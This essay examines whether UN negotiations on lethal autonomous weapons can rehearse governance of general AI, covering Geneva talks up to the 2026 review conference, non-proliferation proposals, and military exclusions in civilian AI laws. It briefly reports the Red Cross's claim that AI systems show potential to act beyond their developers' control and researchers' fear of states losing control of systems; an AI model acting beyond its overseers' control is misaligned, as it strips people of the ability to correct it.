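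Civilian engineers can learn from military testing only if armed forces publish the results. Any boatbuilder could copy the physical button that the US Navy added to its drone boats after the accident in California. But the full report on the Patriot shootdowns is secret, and armed forces don't publish how often their targeting software picks the wrong person. Bogosian's argument would be stronger if an international agreement required armed forces to report their failures.

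The two sides also disagree about which earlier treaty to learn from. Bogosian wondered whether the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines had taught anyone much about coordinating on AGI. The Institute's author preferred the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the major powers did join. That treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it. People drafting an AGI treaty should remember this, but they don't need to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons first to learn it.

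### Keeping the weapons from spreading

In *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, the political scientist Robert Trager responds to Russell's case for a ban by pointing out that major powers don't give up militarily important technologies for which they have no substitute. He suggests that they might instead agree to stop autonomous weapons from spreading, particularly the advanced and effective ones. Countries that gave up this means of defence would want security guarantees in return. Trager admits that the plan is neither simple nor ideal and may not succeed, but thinks it could be worth trying.

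It may be too late to apply Trager's approach to cheap weapons. The Russian drones that Ukrainian investigators examined carried a computer that almost anybody can buy. The approach might suit general AI better, because the most capable models need large numbers of specialised chips that few companies can make.

But non-proliferation lets the leading states keep developing the technology. That is reasonable if the main danger is that terrorists or small dictatorships will acquire it. It does nothing to prevent a leading state from losing control of its own system, which is the danger that most worries alignment researchers. A successful non-proliferation treaty for weapons would therefore be much better practice for preventing the misuse of AGI than for preventing misalignment.

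### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The dry run for rules on general AI dates back to at least 2013, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three such meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, after which the parties set up a formal group of government experts.

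Campaigners hoped that the convention's 2021 review conference would tell this group to negotiate a treaty. According to the campaign Stop Killer Robots, the group instead got ten days of meetings for 2022 and an ambiguous instruction to consider "possible measures". In 2023 the parties went a little further and told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The experts could write parts of an agreement but not assume that it would be a treaty. According to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Dutch Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, this was the group's first three-year mandate, and the parties wanted the group to finish before the end of 2025 if possible.

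It finished on 4 September 2026, when it adopted its report by consensus, as its chair later told a United Nations committee. To reach consensus, it accepted changes to provisions that had wide support. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on these changes. The final text no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and refers only to international humanitarian law instead of to all international law. Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

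These cuts weaken the weapons talks as a rehearsal for rules on general AI more than they weaken the protection of civilians. Even without the word "predictability", the law of war forbids attacks whose effects the attacker can't limit. No comparable body of law covers general AI, so an agreement about it would have to deal directly with the subjects the negotiators removed: how companies design their systems and whether anyone can predict or explain what those systems do.

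Meanwhile the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution, repeatedly voted for action. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for a new resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The Red Cross reads it as a call to negotiate an instrument. But such resolutions don't bind anyone, and a government gives up little by voting for one.

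The convention can adopt binding protocols only if none of its 128 parties objects, so any one of them can block progress. The 2025 annual meeting of the parties lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross had called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Delegates were still repeating that deadline in UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. By the time the review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, it was too late to meet it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair one of the main committees, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028.

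The conference ended on 21 November. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit themselves to binding rules. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives the agreed verb as "develop" and reports that some delegations had objected to "negotiate". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may still recommend a binding protocol, and quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that this possibility is "still open".

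Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Russian objections to the rules of procedure also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. A diplomat quoted in CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* said that the military powers had put up many obstacles to a protocol, but that it was still possible and the mandate was short.

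The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, was less forgiving, complaining that states had found it sufficient "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". If the experts meet their new deadline, 14 years will have passed between the first meeting and the first agreed text, which states would then have to ratify. Talks on general AI that began in 2026 and moved at the same speed would produce a text in 2040.

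Some observers now want to move the negotiations out of the convention to a forum where no single state can block the result. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and for cluster munitions in 2008, without the United States or Russia. Those treaties have been worthwhile because many countries used these weapons and many gave them up. A treaty on general AI without the United States or China would leave out most of the companies that build the leading models. Negotiating outside the convention is the most likely way to get a weapons treaty, but it would therefore be the least useful practice for negotiating one on general AI.

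### An easy case that became hard

Failed talks on autonomous weapons could be worse for the prospects of an AGI agreement than no talks at all. If states can't agree on what the Institute called the easiest case, people may conclude that an agreement on AGI is hopeless. Governments may also learn that they can obstruct such talks without consequences.

The Institute's description was more plausible in 2020 than it is now. Bogosian disputed it even then, because arms companies and national security concerns could create powerful support for the weapons. He predicted that agreement would get harder as the weapons became more useful in battle. Since then, both armies in Ukraine have used drones that can finish an attack without a pilot. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (ICRC, 2026), a Red Cross appeal to the negotiators, describes an arms race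 that is speeding up the development and use of autonomous weapons.

The deadlock in Geneva is therefore evidence about regulating a technology that armies already value. It is weaker evidence about regulating a technology before armies depend on it, though that time may be passing for general AI too, since American forces already use general models. The states that obstructed the weapons talks would also not all matter equally to an agreement on AGI. Russia did much to hold up the talks, but neither Russia nor Israel is among the leading developers of general AI, so an AGI agreement could do without them more easily than a weapons treaty could, though it would still need the United States.

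The Institute had hoped that rules for weapons would help with general AI, but the Red Cross has also used fear of general AI to argue for rules on weapons. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) quotes the Red Cross's statement after the conference, which said that AI systems were showing their potential to act beyond the control of those who develop, test or use them. The Red Cross gave this as a reason to hurry with rules for weapons.

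### Laws that leave armies out

Practice in one negotiation helps most if the same institutions conduct the next. For AI, governments have mostly kept civilian and military matters apart.

| Instrument | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act (2024), Article 2(3) | AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" |
| Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI (2024), Article 3(4) | Matters relating to national defence |
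| UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025), which set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI | Everything outside the "non-military domain" |

The word "exclusively" narrows the European exclusion. Under a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, a system sold for both civilian and military purposes remains subject to the law. A chatbot is therefore still covered even if some soldiers use it, though a version built only for national security work, as Claude Gov was in the United States, would presumably be exempt.

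The text of the Council of Europe's convention goes further, because besides leaving out defence, it allows governments not to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests (Article 3(2)). The Geneva group has the opposite limit, since its mandate covers lethal autonomous weapons but not AI in general. A general model that draws up a target list for a person to approve could fall outside both, because the civilian rules may exclude it as military and the weapons talks may exclude it as advice.

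These exclusions weaken the dry-run argument, but there is a good reason for them. Governments guard their control of defence closely, and many would have refused to sign civilian rules that covered their armies. If the drafters of the AI Act had insisted on including weapons, the disagreements that have delayed the Geneva talks might have delayed the Act too. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, makes a more modest prediction than the Institute's. It predicts that the choices states make about autonomous weapons will shape the regulation of military AI more broadly, which could happen even if no lesson carried over to civilian law.

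### Military secrecy and civilian research

Autonomous weapons could also affect the rules on general AI without any treaty. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) that military demand could lead governments to restrict civilian research. When machines replace soldiers, fewer of a country's own people die in its wars, which makes wars politically easier to start. Rival powers might then fight more small conflicts, any of which could escalate. As autonomous weapons became more valuable, states would race to improve them and treat advances in AI as secrets. Researchers could find it harder to publish their work or share it with colleagues abroad.

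Bogosian doubts the first step. He accepts that governments may care far more about losing soldiers than machines. But assuming that half of those killed are civilians, he calculates that robots would increase total casualties only if that difference came to more than a third of the total cost of war. He says robots could raise or lower casualties, and might do more harm in foreign interventions than in wars of national defence. Nobody has measured how much governments care about the difference, so we don't know whether it exceeds his threshold.

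The second step has a precedent. Until the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export, although banks and ordinary computer users needed it too. A commenter on Bogosian's essay feared that states would likewise find it harder to share information about AI as its military significance grew. The reply was that armies would keep only their own AI secret, just as navies keep warship designs secret without making cruise liners less safe.

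That comparison was more convincing when armies and civilians used different software. Warships and cruise ships are different products, but the Pentagon has bought versions of the same models that companies sell to the public. If the government decides that a model's training methods are a military secret, safety researchers outside the company lose access to them too.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore want limits on autonomous weapons, and more openness from the people who build them, partly to protect research. An agreement could protect research even if its negotiators learned nothing they could use again. But an agreement to keep advanced weapons from spreading, as Trager proposes, would probably require governments to control the export of chips, software and expertise. Those controls would stop some safety researchers from sharing their work.
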